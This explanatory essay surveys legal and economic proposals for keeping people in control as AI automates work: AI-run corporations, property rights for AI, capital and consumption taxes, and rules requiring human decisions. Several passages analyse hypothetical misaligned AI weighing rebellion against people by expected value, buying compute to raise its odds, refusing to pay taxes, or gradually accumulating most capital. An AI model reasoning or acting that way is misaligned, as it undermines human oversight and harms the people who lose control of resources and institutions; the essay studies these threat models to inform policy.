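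AI managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it, because a fine would take away money and compute they need for their goals. A-corps that gave the key to agents with different goals would lose their assets and eventually fail. This selection argument has a similar weakness to the earlier ones, because competition would favour A-corps that hold on to their resources, which may not be the ones that serve their owners best.

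Much of what this scheme needs already exists. States register companies, banks verify their customers, and Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise some organisations governed by software. But nobody has tried the whole scheme. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people to join voluntarily, so they would require agents to register before taking economically significant actions and businesses to check the registration. Agents based in countries without such rules could still cause harm, unless the countries where they did business refused to deal with them.

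Arbel and colleagues would let owners lose no more than they had invested, as in an ordinary company. This can make dangerous plans profitable for owners. For example, an owner might put $50,000 into an A-corp whose plan will earn $20,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but her expected loss is only $500. If she had to insure against the full damage, the premium would be around $100,000 and she would drop the plan. Existing law sometimes lets courts take an owner's personal assets, and Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if the first version of their proposal failed.

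### Should AI systems have property of their own?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the proposal's three authors, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. As Caputo summarises it, they would give AI systems private law rights to encourage them to cooperate with people. AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue to enforce them, but could not vote.

The argument is about AI that already has aims its makers didn't intend. If it can't own anything, it has little to lose by breaking the rules. If a rebellion has a 10% chance of winning it $100 million in resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing, rebelling is worth $10 million on average, and obeying is worth nothing. If it could earn $15 million by trading peacefully, it would do better to cooperate.

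But if the chance of a successful rebellion rose to 20%, rebellion would be worth $20 million, and the peaceful income would no longer deter it. Property might raise that chance, because the AI could use its income to buy compute or hire people. The rights would therefore work best while people could still defeat the AI.

A second objection is that these rights could speed up the loss of human control even if AI systems never rebel. In Trammell and Patel's account, most wealth eventually goes to those who save the most and can commit to keep saving, and this may be much easier for AI systems than for people. If AI systems owned 1% of all capital and their holdings grew 10% a year while people's grew 5%, they would own half of it after about 99 years. If their holdings grew 20% a year instead, it would take about 34 years.

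Arbel and colleagues reply to the similar objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They say that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop one that turns against people.

This reply is more convincing for companies with human owners than for AI that owns property itself. The human owner of an A-corp can withdraw its assets and close it. If the AI had a right to the assets, the law would have made it an independent actor, and revoking that right could provoke the conflict that Salib and Goldstein want to avoid. No country has tested whether such rights make AI more cooperative.

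### Votes and offices that stay with people

If only people can vote and hold office, AI cannot outvote them by copying itself. But people's votes help them only if the candidates they elect can keep their promises.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if human work lost most of its value. They expect redistribution to become easier for two reasons. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters may be more willing to tax income from inherited wealth, which the public tends to see as less deserved than pay.

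Trammell and Patel also question whether people have political power only because production needs them. People can have power because they can cause destruction, and AI may give more people that ability, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They compare the loss of useful work to the decline of physical labour. People no longer get exercise from their jobs, so they go to the gym. Similarly, societies could deliberately give people the power they used to get from working.

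The ability to cause destruction is a poor basis for preserving the influence of human institutions. If 100 million people could each release a deadly virus and only one in ten million did so, there would still be ten releases. Spreading the power to block actions would be safer. For instance, the law could require officials from several parties to approve any use of automated police against a crowd, with software that wouldn't start without a separate key from each official. Trammell and Patel don't propose a specific design, and a government that controlled the software might be able to remove the key requirement.

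Voters can still restrict the AI industry, as they did with data centres, and they would do better to set up these safeguards while soldiers can still refuse orders.

### Taxes that reach capital

If most people lost their pay, governments would need money to support them while collecting less from taxes on pay. The table shows a country that taxes pay at 30% and income from capital at 15%.

| For every $100 of national income | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
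|---|---|---|
| Tax on pay | $18 | $3 |
| Tax on capital income | $6 | $13.50 |
| Total revenue | $24 | $16.50 |

The government would have to raise the rate on capital income to about 23% (21/90) to bring revenue back to $24. If AI raised national income by more than 45%, the old rates would bring in as much money as before, but many more people might need it.

Higher taxes on pay couldn't fill the gap. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on pay can raise, as a share of output, is

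s/(1 + εs).

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum drops from 46% to 9.5% of output as the labour share falls from 60% to 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. Under a 25% sales tax, $100 of savings buys $80 worth of goods, whether the owner spends the money now or in 20 years. The tax therefore takes a share of existing wealth without discouraging saving. But a 40% tax on investment income cuts a 5% return to 3%, which leaves a saver with 2% less after one year and 32% less after 20. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. If the government paid out the revenue equally, poor people would gain the most.

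A consumption tax raises little from owners who reinvest almost everything, and nothing from AI systems that use resources for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model the second case with an AI that owns all the capital. Each year, the state takes a share of what remains after the AI spends some on its own goals. A larger share lets people consume more now but slows the growth of capital. In the simplest version, the best share is the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If people care more about steady consumption and capital would grow 20% a year without the tax, the best share rises to about 11%.

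The model assumes that the AI pays, which is plausible if human owners and courts still control it. But an independent AI that held all the world's capital might be able to refuse to pay.

Capital can also leave, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier. Today, a factory needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space. Owners can build their next machines elsewhere instead of moving existing ones. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If she reinvests her income in the other country, she will have twice as much there after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

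Albrecht adds that savers can avoid the tax even if every country agrees on the same rate, because they can spend their money instead of investing it. There would then be fewer machines for people to work with, so wages would fall. The effect could be very large when capital earns 90% of income. If savers insist on 5% after tax and machines never wear out, raising the tax rate from 15% to 23% means capital must earn 6.5% before tax instead of 5.9%. In the production formula that Korinek and Lockwood use, the capital stock would have to shrink by almost two-thirds to raise returns that much. Output would fall by about 60% in the long run, and the higher tax rate would raise less money than the lower one.

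That is an extreme case, because it assumes that savers never accept a lower return. Trammell and Patel agree that taxing capital would slow growth, but they would still tax it to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is a good reason to start with taxes on consumption and on things that nobody can move or produce more of, such as land. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for at most 5% of income, so even taxing away all of that income would not close the $7.50 gap in the table.

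Countries can tax mobile capital more heavily if they act together. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, though the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own companies. Governments can punish tax havens today at little cost to themselves because most havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They have some hope that AI could help governments detect cheating and make binding promises to each other. An agreement would be easier to reach before any country had become such a haven.

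### Decisions that people have to make

The law can keep people involved even where AI would be cheaper. A California law signed in 2026 bans employers from firing workers solely on an AI's decision, and Delaware requires company directors to be human. Such rules keep a person in place who can refuse, hear an appeal or answer for a mistake in court. They also protect some jobs, though probably not many.

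A person who reviews an AI's recommendations may approve all of them. A manager with 200 recommendations about workers to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. To ensure that she makes the decisions herself, the law could require her to see the evidence, hear from the worker and record her reasons. Courts may also treat a decision as automated even if a person formally approved it. European Union law has limited fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

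Whether these rules survive competition depends partly on how often they require a person to decide. If a firm with 1,000 workers dismisses 50 a year and each review takes ten hours at $60 an hour, the rule costs it $30,000 a year, or $30 per worker. A firm is unlikely to lose its market over that. An online shop that changes a million prices a day couldn't have a person approve each one, so a law requiring this would put heavy pressure on it to cheat, move or close.

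A rule is also weaker if firms can avoid it by moving. If a country requires every lender that serves its residents to have a human review refused loans, foreign lenders gain no advantage. The same is true of a dismissal rule that covers everyone who works in the state, although a firm could hire elsewhere or use AI instead of hiring. A rule about how factories are run is weaker, because a firm can produce abroad and import the goods.

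War puts countries under the greatest pressure to hand decisions to AI. An army that waits for an officer to approve every shot may lose to one whose drones fire without approval. Each side might prefer that both kept people in charge, but neither can easily check whether the other's software requires human approval. Human control of weapons therefore probably requires an agreement with inspections, whereas a state can act alone to protect its workers from automatic dismissal.

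### Would a personal AI representative be enough?

Another idea is to give everyone an AI agent that acts only for them. It could read proposed laws, appeal a refused benefit, compare investments and explain how a politician voted.

Such agents could also help people act together. If ten million people each let an agent invest $5,000 for them, they would together have $50 billion, enough to get into deals that are now closed to small investors. Agents could find everyone affected by a new rule and organise a complaint within hours. Such coordination may be their greatest benefit, because large groups often lose to small ones that are easier to organise.

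But a representative can't offer what its client doesn't have. A tenant's agent may find her a cheaper room or a law that protects her, but it can't persuade a landlord who cares only about money to turn down a computing firm's higher offer. Someone without capital, useful work or an effective vote would have nothing to bargain with in any negotiation.

People represented by AI agents would face opponents who have agents too. Trammell and Patel expect people with the same budget to get equally good AI investment advice, so people with larger budgets would still get better advice. The company that supplies an agent could also influence its recommendations. A public body could provide a basic agent for everyone and let outsiders inspect it, but people would need another source of advice in disputes with the government.

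Personal representatives would therefore do the most for people who still had votes, savings or legal rights but found them hard to use. An agent could tell a tenant about a rent law, but the law would help her only if voters had been able to pass it and a court would enforce it against her landlord.
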